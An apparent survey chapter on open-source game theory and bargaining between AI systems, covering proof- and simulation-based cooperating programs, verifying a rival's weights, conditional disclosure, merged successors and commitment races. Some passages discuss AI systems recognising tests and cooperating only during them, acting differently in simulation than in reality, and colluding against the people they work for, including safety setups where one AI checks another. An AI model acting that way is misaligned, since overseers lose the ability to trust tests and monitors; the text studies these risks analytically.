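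Barasz and colleagues consider it obviously correct to defect against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Oesterheld is less sure, because a player might choose at random between CooperateBot and a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. An opponent that sees CooperateBot's code cannot tell whether it is in the real game or being tested by the second program, so defecting could lead the second program to defect against it. Filan replied that most things in the world are not agents, and that nobody should reward a water bottle for "cooperating". Whether to defect therefore depends on how likely it is that a strategic designer is behind the cooperation. Between two powerful AI systems, that possibility would be hard to dismiss.

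### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as first defined searches through infinitely many proofs, so it would never stop if it found none that worked. Andrew Critch removed this obstacle in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) by considering programs that stop after trying every proof up to some length k. This bounded FairBot is also called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

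Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the proof system can prove that, for every k above some value, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. By the bounded theorem, p(k) then has such a proof for every k above some threshold. If p(k) is the statement that two DUPOCs with limit k cooperate, the condition holds because each DUPOC cooperates if it finds such a proof. Two DUPOCs therefore cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if those limits differ.

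The theorem does not specify how large is large enough. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem, and notes that a good bound would show how much computation cooperation needs, not just that it is possible. The time needed also depends on the search order. If DUPOC tries all character strings in alphabetical order, its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem does not depend on the order, so two programs that try the known proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. That shortcut is less useful against unfamiliar opponents, for which nobody has prepared a proof.

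Programs can also cooperate when each can only prove that the other will probably cooperate. Suppose a program looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. Critch and colleagues show that two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or at least 90 percent if q is 0.95. This makes the approach somewhat more relevant to AI systems whose behavior is partly random. The opponent must still be easy to analyze, because DUPOC defects if the opponent's code is too tangled for it to prove anything about, even if the opponent would have cooperated.

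Reasoning about these programs by hand is error-prone, so Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, had a computer check it. Earlier work assumed that the programs' proof system had certain efficiency properties. Duclaux and colleagues chose a specific system, proved that it had the properties they needed, and formalized the theory in Lean, a proof-checking program. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but this does not affect their reliability, because Lean accepts only valid steps.

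The work confirmed that two DUPOCs cooperate and settled the open problem of what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD with the same limit. In the chosen proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. The swap also turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC, so the two must make opposite moves. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

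Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues, who had concluded that a program called DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. If it finds such a proof, it defects, and the claim "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is then automatically true because DIMCID does not cooperate. The proof is therefore self-fulfilling, and with a large enough limit on its proof search, DIMCID defects against everyone. Experts in the field missed that this precaution against exploitation leads to unconditional defection, even though the program is only a few lines long.

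PrudentBot is harder to analyze because its second test can require a proof that another program's search will fail. A bounded PrudentBot would need to find that proof within the same length limit as the failed search, and it is unknown whether a proof that short exists. Two bounded PrudentBots cooperate if it does and defect otherwise. The same kind of uncertainty affects 9 of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in the study.

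### Simulating the opponent

Proofs are of little use against a large neural network, whose behavior may be impossible to derive from its code. A program could instead simulate its opponent and make the same move. The simplest version fails when two such programs meet, because each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever makes a move.

Oesterheld's solution, in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), is a program called εGroundedFairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation can start another, but at every level the program has probability ε of cooperating immediately, so the chain ends with probability 1. If ε = 0.05, the chain contains 19 simulations on average, and the chance of more than 100 is below 1 percent.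 The innermost program cooperates, and each program above it copies that move, so both real players cooperate and get 3 each.

Suppose one player submits DefectBot instead. εGroundedFairBot cooperates with it 5 percent of the time. Otherwise it simulates DefectBot, which defects, so it defects too. DefectBot gets 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, much less than the 3 it would have gotten by cooperating. A program that defected at random in one game out of ten would get about 2.9, which is also less than 3. With these payoffs, full cooperation remains the best reply as long as ε is at most one third. A smaller ε gives defectors less to exploit but requires more simulations.

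Oesterheld compares his program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The program's outright cooperation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to the previous round. Many other strategies for repeated games can be turned into programs in the same way, if they depend only on the opponent's last move.

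A program that relies on proof can also cooperate with one that relies on simulation. Oesterheld's example pairs εGroundedFairBot with a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is easy to prove, because εGroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's simulated move. PrudentBot, however, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent always defects against DefectBot. No such proof exists for εGroundedFairBot, which cooperates with DefectBot 5 percent of the time, so PrudentBot will not cooperate with it. Two designs that each cooperate with their own copies can therefore fail to cooperate with each other.

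### More than two players

With three players, εGroundedFairBot would have to simulate two opponents, each of which would simulate two more. If ε is 0.05, each program starts 1.9 further simulations on average, so the process will most likely never end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, keeps the simulations finite, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example where this is not enough.

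In one three-player game, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate or defect, and player 1 can cooperate or punish one of them. If all three cooperate, each gets 6. If player 2 defects while the others cooperate, it gets 11. Punishment by player 1 alone reduces this to 8, so player 2 still gains by defecting. Player 2 does worse by defecting only if player 1 punishes it and player 3 defects too, which together reduce its payoff to 5. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 cannot tell whom to punish, because player 2 may have defected first or may have been penalizing player 3 for an earlier defection.

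To solve this problem, Cooper and colleagues propose giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε, and treats that count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it moves at once. Otherwise it simulates all the players in the earlier rounds, giving them the list with some numbers removed from the start. The simulated programs then have fewer rounds to look back on, so the nested simulations must end. Each program sees the whole history and can identify who defected first. This method lets players sustain any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than its minimax value.

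Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, although they can still sustain full cooperation in the three-player example. Nobody yet knows exactly which outcomes these programs can reach. AI systems with different owners might therefore benefit from a public source of random numbers that none of them controls, which seems a smaller requirement than disclosing their code.

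### Seeing only part of the code

Real systems may know each other only partly. For example, one might be able to send another test questions, or know only that both come from the same company. To model this, Duclaux and colleagues give each program probabilities for which program it is facing, and vary how accurate these are.

Partial information about the other player's program provably makes no difference if each player can change what its own program does without changing what the other side observes. A player could then replace a cooperative program with a defecting one that looks the same, so the stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Information helps only if it would reveal the defection it is meant to deter. Test questions, for example, do not deter defection if a program can recognize them as tests and cooperate only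 during them.

Duclaux and colleagues then ran simulations with eight programs, in which the more successful ones became more common over time. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about an opponent's identity that the information removed. When the information described how the programs behave and a program needed to be at least 80 percent confident before cooperating, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

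The exact threshold depends on the eight programs and is weak evidence about real AI systems, which are far more complicated. The general pattern is more plausible, but it is only partly good news. Many safety methods use one AI system to check another, so the study treats mutual cooperation as a model of collusion. Levine also warns that systems transparent to each other could make agreements against the people they work for, and that people might not detect these agreements.

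### Copies that cannot see each other

Two identical systems might cooperate without reading each other's code. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason alike should expect to reach the same decision. They would then get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so both should cooperate. He called this *superrationality*. Anatol Rapoport had made a similar argument in the 1960s. Howard compared the players to two good students who get the same answer to the same arithmetic problem.

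Whether the argument works depends on what it means to choose rationally. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act with the best expected outcome, given everything the choice indicates about the world. *Causal decision theory* recommends the act with the best expected effects. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability r, whichever choice that is. On the evidential view, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r. Cooperation is better if r is greater than 5/7, about 71 percent. An exact copy in an identical situation would easily exceed this threshold.

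Causal decision theorists object that a player's cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate but does not cause it to. If the copy cooperates with probability x, cooperating is worth 3x and defecting is worth 4x + 1, which is more for every value of x. Defenders of superrationality answer that pairs who reason their way get 3 each, while pairs of causal reasoners get 1 each. Causal decision theorists reply that a player whose copy cooperates could have got 5 by defecting, and that a player could not have got 3 if the copy was going to defect.

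The same dispute arises in *Newcomb's problem*, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box if and only if it expected the player to leave the second box. Evidential theory favors taking only the closed box, while causal theory favors taking both. Philosophers have not settled the question. Barasz and colleagues note that Hofstadter's stronger claim, that knowing the other player has similar mental abilities is enough to justify cooperating, is especially controversial.

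The dispute has practical consequences for AI systems because two copies of one language model could easily find themselves on opposite sides of a deal, whereas people rarely meet anyone who thinks exactly as they do. If the model reasons causally, the copies may defect against each other even though they are identical. But when the players can read each other's code, even a causal reasoner can endorse cooperation, because the choice of program affects the other side's move.

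In the 2023 paper *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld and four co-authors studied an intermediate case. As Duclaux and colleagues describe the setting, each program learns only one number, which measures how similar the two programs are, and uses it to choose a probability of cooperating. A program might cooperate if the difference is small and defect otherwise. If a player replaces such a program with one that defects, the difference grows, and the other program defects in response. This makes cooperation stable, as with CliqueBot, but doesn't require exact copies or full access to the code. However, the measure has to detect differences that affect whether a program cooperates. A program that defected despite scoring as nearly identical would get 5, because the other program would cooperate.

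### What the results assume

The results on program games require each program to see the code its opponent actually runs. If B could show A the code of FairBot but run DefectBot, A would cooperate and get 0. How one AI system could verify another's code is a separate problem. Cooperation between copies raises the same difficulty, since a system would need some reason to believe that its opponent is a copy and is in the same situation.

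The reader must also understand the code, or at least be able to run it. The code of a trained neural network consists largely of numbers, and a rival could have all of them and still be unable to prove anything about what the network will do. Simulation avoids this difficulty, but the calculation for εGroundedFairBot assumes that the opponent behaves in the simulation as it does in the real game. A system that could tell the two apart would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, earning a payoff of 5.

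Finally, the players need compatible ideas of which outcome to aim for. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the natural choice, yet a program that cooperates only for the 3.8 to 1.8 split and one that cooperates only for 3 each will defect against each other. The electricity dispute has no natural choice. If fighting is the worst that each system can do to the other, Tennenholtz's theorem allows any division in the bargaining range, so the systems could read all of each other's code and still submit programs that require different shares.

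## Proving intentions, binding a successor and merging goals

A participant in a discussion in the online post *Proof of Collusion* points out that a system may show its rival a cooperative program while running a different one. In the power-station case, A therefore needs to verify that B runs the code it shows. For a neural network, that includes the *weights*, the numbers acquired in training that largely determine the network's behavior. A also needs to work out what a system with those weights would do.

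A does not need to be certain that what B shows it is genuine. Suppose A catches a fake with probability d, and both systems then defect. With the usual payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, B gets 3 from honest cooperation and an average of 5(1 − d) + d = 5 − 4d from showing a fake, so B does better by being honest if d is above one half. A has to catch a larger share of fakes when B has more to gain. If a successful deception let B seize everything A has, and this were worth 50 to B instead of 5, A would have to catch about 96 percent of them.

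### Checking what a rival runs

B could give A a copy of itself to run and examine, as Clifton suggests. This is possible with present technology, since the weights of a large neural network are easy to copy. A would learn how the copy behaves in the situations A tests, but not whether the same system runs B's data center, or whether the copy behaves well only because it recognizes a test. A could in principle detect that kind of pretense by reading the weights directly. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, another online post, compares this to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans, and describes it as unworkable without much better tools for interpreting networks.

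Even code that people can read may hide harmful behavior. *Constructability*, a proposal for building AI out of ordinary readable code, mentions the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write harmful programs that look innocent. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) doubt that networks trained by separate companies will understand each other's commitments unless the developers deliberately coordinate.

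*Attestation* lets A check which program B is running. B's processor contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When the processor loads a program, it computes a short fingerprint of the program and signs it with the key. A can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the weights B showed. A match indicates that a genuine chip has loaded those weights, however large the network is. Manufacturers already sell data-center processors that can do this. But A has to trust the manufacturer and hope that B has not extracted the key, as security researchers have done with some commercial processors. *Proof of Collusion* suggests combining sealed processors with audits of the factories that make them and mathematical proofs about the chip designs, but even then A would not know what the network will do.

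Cryptography could remove the need to trust a manufacturer. B would publish a fingerprint of its weights and attach a short proof to each output showing that those weights produced it from a given input. A could check the proof without seeing the weights. However, producing such proofs takes far more computation than running the network, and public demonstrations up to 2025 mostly used language models much smaller than the leading ones. The proofs also cover only the outputs B chooses to prove, so B could prove that its network answered "cooperate" and then let another program sabotage A's equipment.

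A and B could also build a new machine together, with each watching every step. Wei Dai thought this much easier than verifying an existing system, because both sides see what goes into the new one. That is plausible for a program that both can understand, but less so for a neural network. Two systems could watch an entire training run and agree on every weight in the resulting network without knowing what goals it had acquired.

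By 2026, B could give A fairly good evidence of which weights a particular chip was running, but much weaker evidence of how those weights would behave. B would also have trouble proving that it had no second data center running something else, a familiar problem in arms inspection. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency their theory requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that schemes in which agents reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different agents' versions may be incompatible.

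### Revealing strength without exposing a weakness

A system that could prove everything about itself might still prefer not to. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 does not know how strong Country 2 is, or in which of two places Country 2 has a weak point. Inspectors assessing Country 2's strength would also find its weak point.

The same thing could happen in the power-station dispute. Suppose B would win a fight with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, and A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is strong. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, so a fight is worth 0.5 to a strong B and 0.1 to a weak one. If A demands 0.5 of the electricity, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.9, a weak B accepts but a strong B fights, and A gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 on average. This is more than 0.5, so A demands 0.9, and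 they fight if B is strong.

A strong B could prevent the fight by letting A inspect its data center, but the inspection would also show A which of B's two cooling plants is unprotected. Sabotaging that plant would gain A 0.1 and cost B 0.2, while attacking the other would cost A 0.15, so A attacks neither while it has to guess which one is unprotected. After an inspection, A would demand 0.5 and also sabotage the unprotected plant. That would leave B with 0.3, so B prefers to fight for 0.5.

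If B could prove its strength without revealing anything else, secrecy might end on its own. The strongest systems would have reason to prove their strength. Silence would then suggest weakness, so the next strongest would prove theirs too. Economists call this *unraveling*. It can fail when proof of strength also reveals a weak point.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to make disclosure depend on what the other side has committed to. Their scheme has four steps.

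1. Each system submits a *device*, which contains one rule for disclosing private information and another for acting.
2. Each disclosure rule checks the other system's device. If it is the agreed one, the rule reveals the information, and otherwise it reveals nothing.
3. If both devices are the agreed ones, they carry out a deal that depends on the facts revealed. Here, A might get 0.9 if B is weak and 0.4 if B is strong, and leave the cooling plants alone in both cases.
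4. If one system submits a different device, the other's device punishes it by choosing whatever keeps its expected payoff lowest.

With this deal, nobody fights, and A gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 on average instead of 0.78. A strong B gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and a weak B still gets 0.1.

Neither side gains by submitting a different device. If B did, A's device would keep A's secrets and punish B. A must be able to keep its secrets, because B could otherwise use them against it. B would then get no more than it could secure against a hostile and opaque opponent, and the agreed deal already gives B at least that much, whether B is strong or weak. The same reasoning applies to A. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that every achievable deal that gives each player at least this much is an equilibrium, and that some of these deals are efficient.

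A mediator who had to rely on what the parties said could not offer the same terms, because a weak B would claim to be strong to get 0.6 instead of 0.1. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this incentive to lie can make fully efficient trade impossible between a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation. Verified disclosure avoids the problem because a weak system cannot prove that it is strong.

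The devices in the proof recognize only exact copies of the agreed ones, which was also CliqueBot's weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore extend εGroundedFairBot, the program that simulates its opponent but sometimes cooperates without running the simulation. Their version checks whether the other programs disclose their information and carry out their part of the deal. A shared random signal makes all copies stop their simulations together, so the process ends even with many players. A cheater can gain at most u[(1 − ε)⁻² − 1] from the unconditional cooperation, where u is the largest payoff in the game. If u is 1 and ε is 0.01, that is about 0.02.

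In practice, showing the code could reveal the secrets it was supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each system put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other completely but cannot act on the outside world. The copies report only what the devices permit, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. *Agenda*, a research proposal on trade between developers and AI systems that may not share their aims, describes a similar "negotiation box" in which trusted delegates bargain for each side.

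In the power-station case, A could learn from the box how strong B is without learning which cooling plant is unprotected. This is safer for B than full disclosure in return for a promise not to attack, which would leave A knowing the weak point after the deal. But the systems would have to verify the box, perhaps by building it together. Some cryptographic methods let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs, and researchers have applied them to machine learning. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention them as a possible aid, but leave open how to implement their own program in machine learning. Wasteful and lopsided equilibria also remain possible, as in other program games.

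### A joint successor

Two AI systems could give everything they have to a third instead of making promises that each must keep. Dai's mailing-list message *trade or merge?* (2008) started from the choice companies face between trading and merging. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because of hidden information. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds *agency costs*, the losses caused by managers and employees having interests of their own.

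Dai expected AI systems to find merging more attractive than companies do. Two systems would build a successor that maximizes a weighted average of their *utility functions*, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it. They would check the successor during construction and transfer all their information and assets to it. Because the successor would have no interests besides the ones they gave it, they would avoid agency costs from then on. Dai concluded that a whole society of AI systems might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Minds that could only modify themselves might adopt a common utility function while a trusted third party watched, but that process could stop when two groups remained, because no third party would be left.

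Writers now often call such an arrangement a *value handshake*. Suppose A and B control 100 units of resources between them, each has an even chance of winning a fight, and the fight would destroy 30 units. The winner would get the remaining 70, so each side expects 0.5 × 70 = 35. If they merge on equal terms, the successor has all 100 units and uses 50 for each side's goals, which is 15 more than each would expect from fighting. Any division that gives A between 35 and 65 units would be better for both than fighting.

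A merger could also solve the problem of promises that do not last. In the earlier two-period example, A attacked because B was about to grow stronger and could not bind itself to remain generous. If B handed over its assets before its upgrade, a successor could give A 1.8 and B 0.2 over the two periods, which both prefer to war. B could not demand better terms later because it would no longer exist as a separate power.

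When the two sides want different things, the gain from a compromise can be larger than the damage it avoids. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, gives the example of a contest over wild nature. One side wants to end the suffering of wild animals, and the other wants to preserve ecosystems. If each has an even chance of complete victory, worth 100, the contest is worth 50 to each on average. A compromise that removed the suffering animals that matter least to the preservationists could be worth about 60 to each side. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in *Value handshakes*, adds that a merged system could use each resource for whichever goal it suits best, and would present a united front to any third power.

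### Setting the terms

The terms could reflect relative power. In Alexander's example, an AI that wants paperclips has a 60% chance of winning a war against one that wants thumbtacks, so the two build a successor that makes both in a 60–40 mix. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed another method, which is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without one. If A and B are dividing 100 units, and a fight would destroy 30 of them and leave the rest to the winner, a 60% chance of winning means A expects 42 units from fighting and B expects 28. If A's share of a deal is x, Nash's rule maximizes (x − 42)(72 − x), which gives A 57 units and B 43.

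Both methods leave B better off than fighting, but A prefers the first and B the second. Nash's rule gives the same result even if one side multiplies all its utilities by ten. This helps because two AI systems have no natural common scale for their utilities, so either could try to manipulate a rule that depended on the scale.

The weight a successor gives each party's goals can differ from the share of resources that party receives. Suppose a successor divides 100 units between A's goals, weighted 0.6, and B's, weighted 0.4. If each unit is worth as much as the last, the successor maximizes 0.6x + 0.4(100 − x), where x is A's share, by giving A all 100 units. With equal weights, every division gives the same total, so the successor has no reason to choose an even split. If each side's utility is instead the square root of its share, equal weights do produce an even split, while weights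 of 0.6 and 0.4 produce a split of about 69 to 31. The parties therefore have to work out what the successor would do, not just agree on weights that look fair.

Within two months, Dai (2008) noticed a version of this problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. Dai imagined one AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, and another that wants the same for staples. They cannot both succeed. A successor that maximized the sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was slightly easier, so the other AI would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss, but a standard utility maximizer never strictly prefers a toss between two outcomes to the better of the two. The AIs could still toss the coin first and build a successor to pursue the winner's goal, provided that the loser could not back out.

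### When the two sides expect different things

Merging beliefs causes another difficulty. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a locked safe. Each attempt to open it costs $1, which would be worth 2 if used elsewhere, and the contents are worth 3 to each AI. Each is 90 percent sure of a combination, but they favor different ones. Separately, each would try its own, expecting 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance and expect only 1.35 from trying it, so it would leave the safe shut. The two AIs would foresee this and not merge.

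*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) works out what a joint agent should do instead. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it is green. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet even though neither cares about the color itself.

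No robot with fixed weights can offer both of them 27. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. Above that range Alice always gets everything, and below it Bob does. At exactly one third or two thirds, two choices score equally, but one person still expects no more than 20.

Critch and Russell prove that an agent serving two parties is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party by its own beliefs without being worse for the other by theirs, only if at each step it chooses the action that maximizes

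wA · PA · EA + wB · PB · EB.

Here wA and wB are the starting weights, PA and PB are the probabilities that each party's original beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed, and EA and EB are the utilities each party would expect from the action. The agent judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and shifts weight towards whichever party predicted better. If the starting weights are equal and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's effective weight becomes 90 percent and Bob's 10 percent, so Alice gets the whole cake.

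The weights can shift a lot over time. If A and B start with equal weights, and three events happen that A thought 80 percent likely and B thought 40 percent likely, the ratio of A's weight to B's doubles each time, and A ends up with eight ninths of the total. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights never move, and the result is the fixed weighted sum that a well-known theorem of the economist John Harsanyi recommends.

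Both parties find the arrangement attractive because each expects to win the bets. The result assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which could be true of systems trained on different data. Critch and Russell point out that such a contract helps only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. A losing system would have good reason to leave if it had kept its data centers. A full merger makes the bets enforceable because a system that has handed everything over cannot leave, but a system could then lose nearly all its influence after a few bad predictions.

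### Objections to merging

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* objects that AI systems seem increasingly unlikely to have explicit utility functions. If they don't have them, saying that AIs could merge their utility functions is not much more helpful than saying that people could. In the post's discussion, Dai replies that the argument can be extended. For example, two systems might identify the parts of their networks that rank outcomes and train a successor on a weighted average of the rankings, without writing their goals down. Or systems whose goals are easy to separate out might outcompete the others because they can merge.

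Neither extension is convincing for current networks, because nobody knows how to isolate their goals reliably, and competition would favor systems with separable goals only if they were nearly as capable as other systems. More modestly, the successor could carry out a written treaty, which would avoid part of the objection because it would not require a full account of what either side wants.

Handing over the assets is also dangerous. If A transfers its data centers first, B could keep its own and attack. The systems could guard against this by giving the successor instructions for a failed transfer. If only one system hands over its assets, the successor would use them exactly as that system would have. It would pursue the compromise only if both hand over theirs. Neither side would then lose by transferring, as long as the transfer itself did not leave its assets exposed. Moving the assets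 in small installments would limit that exposure. But B could still hand over every data center that A knows about and keep a hidden one, and it would again be difficult to prove that nothing was missing.

A further objection is that companies already merge and states already form federations, yet people still fight. Dai answers that human institutions have agency costs because they depend on people with private interests, whereas a successor could be built without such interests. This assumes that A and B can build a system that reliably pursues what they intend, which is the intent alignment problem their own makers faced. If they cannot solve it, the successor may serve neither of them. Dai counted it as an advantage that the parties need to check the successor only during construction, but if they miss a mistake and then shut themselves down, nobody will be left to correct it.

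A merger enforces a deal between two systems, but they would still have to agree on who gets what. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that credible commitments could make conflict worse by letting each side lock its successor into a demand that the other will not meet.

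## When commitments conflict

Suppose A and B can prove everything about themselves and bind their successors to any promise. They still have to settle on one deal out of many, and each may bind itself to a different one. Game theorists study this problem with a *demand game*. A and B each demand a share of 100 units of electricity. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise, the systems fight, wreck the power station, and get nothing.

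Every pair of demands that adds up to 100 is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose A expects B to demand either 40 or 60. Demanding 40 gives A 40 for certain, while demanding 60 gives it either 60 or nothing. A therefore expects to get more by demanding 60 if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to demand 40. If B thinks the same about A, both commit to 60 and get nothing.

The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that this can happen if each system needs time to verify what the other has locked in. A could add an escape clause that lowers its demand if B has also locked in 60. But if B learned of the clause, it would have a strong incentive to lock in 60, so A may leave the clause out.

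Two AI systems that can read each other's code can still fail to agree if each has to choose its program before seeing the other's. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. One prefers the first time slot and the other prefers the second, but both would rather meet in a third slot than not at all. Each may expect the other to submit a program that holds out for its own favorite slot but yields to a program that never gives way. The best reply is then a program that never gives way, and if both assistants submit one, the meeting doesn't happen.

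### The race to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that agents may rush to make commitments before they know enough to make them well. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls such agents both cowards and bullies, because they give in to credible threats when resisting would have worse consequences and make threats when they expect others to give in.

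In the demand game, if A learns that B has irrevocably demanded 60, A's best reply is to demand 40, and if B has demanded 99, it is to demand 1. An agent that commits first can therefore get nearly everything if the other agent learns of the commitment and adapts to it.

Which side commits "first" depends on what each side knew when it chose, not on when it acted. If A works out what B will commit to, A will adjust its own demand, even if B has not acted yet. If A commits without studying B, B has to adjust. Thinking longer about the other side can therefore be a disadvantage, although both would gain if both thought longer. Each has a reason to commit early, when it knows least, and two early commitments may clash.

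Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems could fail to see the disaster coming, because the race pushes them to commit before they have become wise enough. He answers the objection that people seldom carry out ruinous threats by arguing that software, unlike people, can bind itself by changing its own code, and that a powerful AI system may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He identifies an incentive to commit early but does not show how often it would outweigh the value of waiting, and he says he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

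Other writers reply that a sound agent would refuse to reward another for committing first. B gains from locking in 60 only if A yields. A could instead follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned of B's commitment. Decision theorists call such an agent *updateless*. If B knows that A's policy is to resist, B has nothing to gain by committing first. But if B has already committed in the belief that A would yield, A's resistance comes too late to deter B, and both get nothing. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so agents may also rush to become updateless.

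*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent system could avoid the other side's influence by committing before simulating that side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author then claimed only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

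### Different ideas of fairness

Two systems could try to avoid the race by each asking only for a fair share, but they can disagree about what is fair. Suppose A can use at most 60 of the 100 units, while B can use them all. Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, gives each 50. A rule that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could get, here 60 and 100, so A gets 37.5 and B gets 62.5. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that bind themselves to punish bullies, but one defines bullying by Nash's rule and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If A used Nash's rule and B used the other, A would demand 50 and B would demand 62.5, and each would treat the other as a bully.

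Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, found a similar failure in learning agents. In one of their games, two players get 4 and 1 if both choose the first option, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing if their choices differ. Three solutions each have a respectable principle behind them: the first option gives the larger total, the second is better for the worse-off player, and a coin toss between the two gives the largest product of average payoffs.

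Stastny and colleagues trained agents in pairs, then matched agents from separate training runs. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar coin-collecting game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate, the newly matched agents usually cooperated. In games with several defensible outcomes, agents with different standards of fairness did much worse.

Stastny and colleagues scored these games from 0 for failed cooperation to 1 for an outcome ideal by at least one of the norms. In a coin game that rewarded the players unequally, two agents that both maximized the total reward scored 0.82, and two that both avoided inequality scored 0.95. When the first player maximized the total and the second avoided inequality, the score fell to 0.12, but with the roles reversed it was 0.92. Some agents also mistook the other's norm for defection and punished it.

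More flexible agents did better. They first checked whether the other agent was following a different norm and, if so, picked again from their own list of acceptable norms. They punished only what still looked like defection. Two such agents scored 0.91 in the unequal coin game. But when a flexible agent meets one that accepts only a single norm, the flexible agent ends up following that norm, so inflexibility is an advantage, as it is in a commitment race. These were small networks in simple games, and each player knew the other's rewards. The experiments show how the failure can happen, but give little evidence of how common it would be among far more capable systems.

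### Refusing at random

A party can be flexible without rewarding stubbornness if the other side never gains by asking for more than a fair share. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, stated the principle in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). An agent should accept a deal that it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and A thinks 50 each is fair. A should reject a deal that gives A 40 and B 60. But it could accept one that gives A 40 and B 49 and wastes the other 11, because B would have done better by agreeing to 50.

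A later version of the idea uses chance instead of waste. If B demands 60 and offers A 40, A accepts with probability just under 5/6 and otherwise refuses, which leaves both with nothing. B's average payoff is then just under 60 × 5/6 = 50, so it gains nothing by asking for 60. A averages about 33, whereas it would get nothing if it always refused. A accepts an offer of 30 with probability just under 5/7, and an offer of 10 with probability just under 5/9. B gains nothing by making these lower offers either, even though A accepts them more than half the time.

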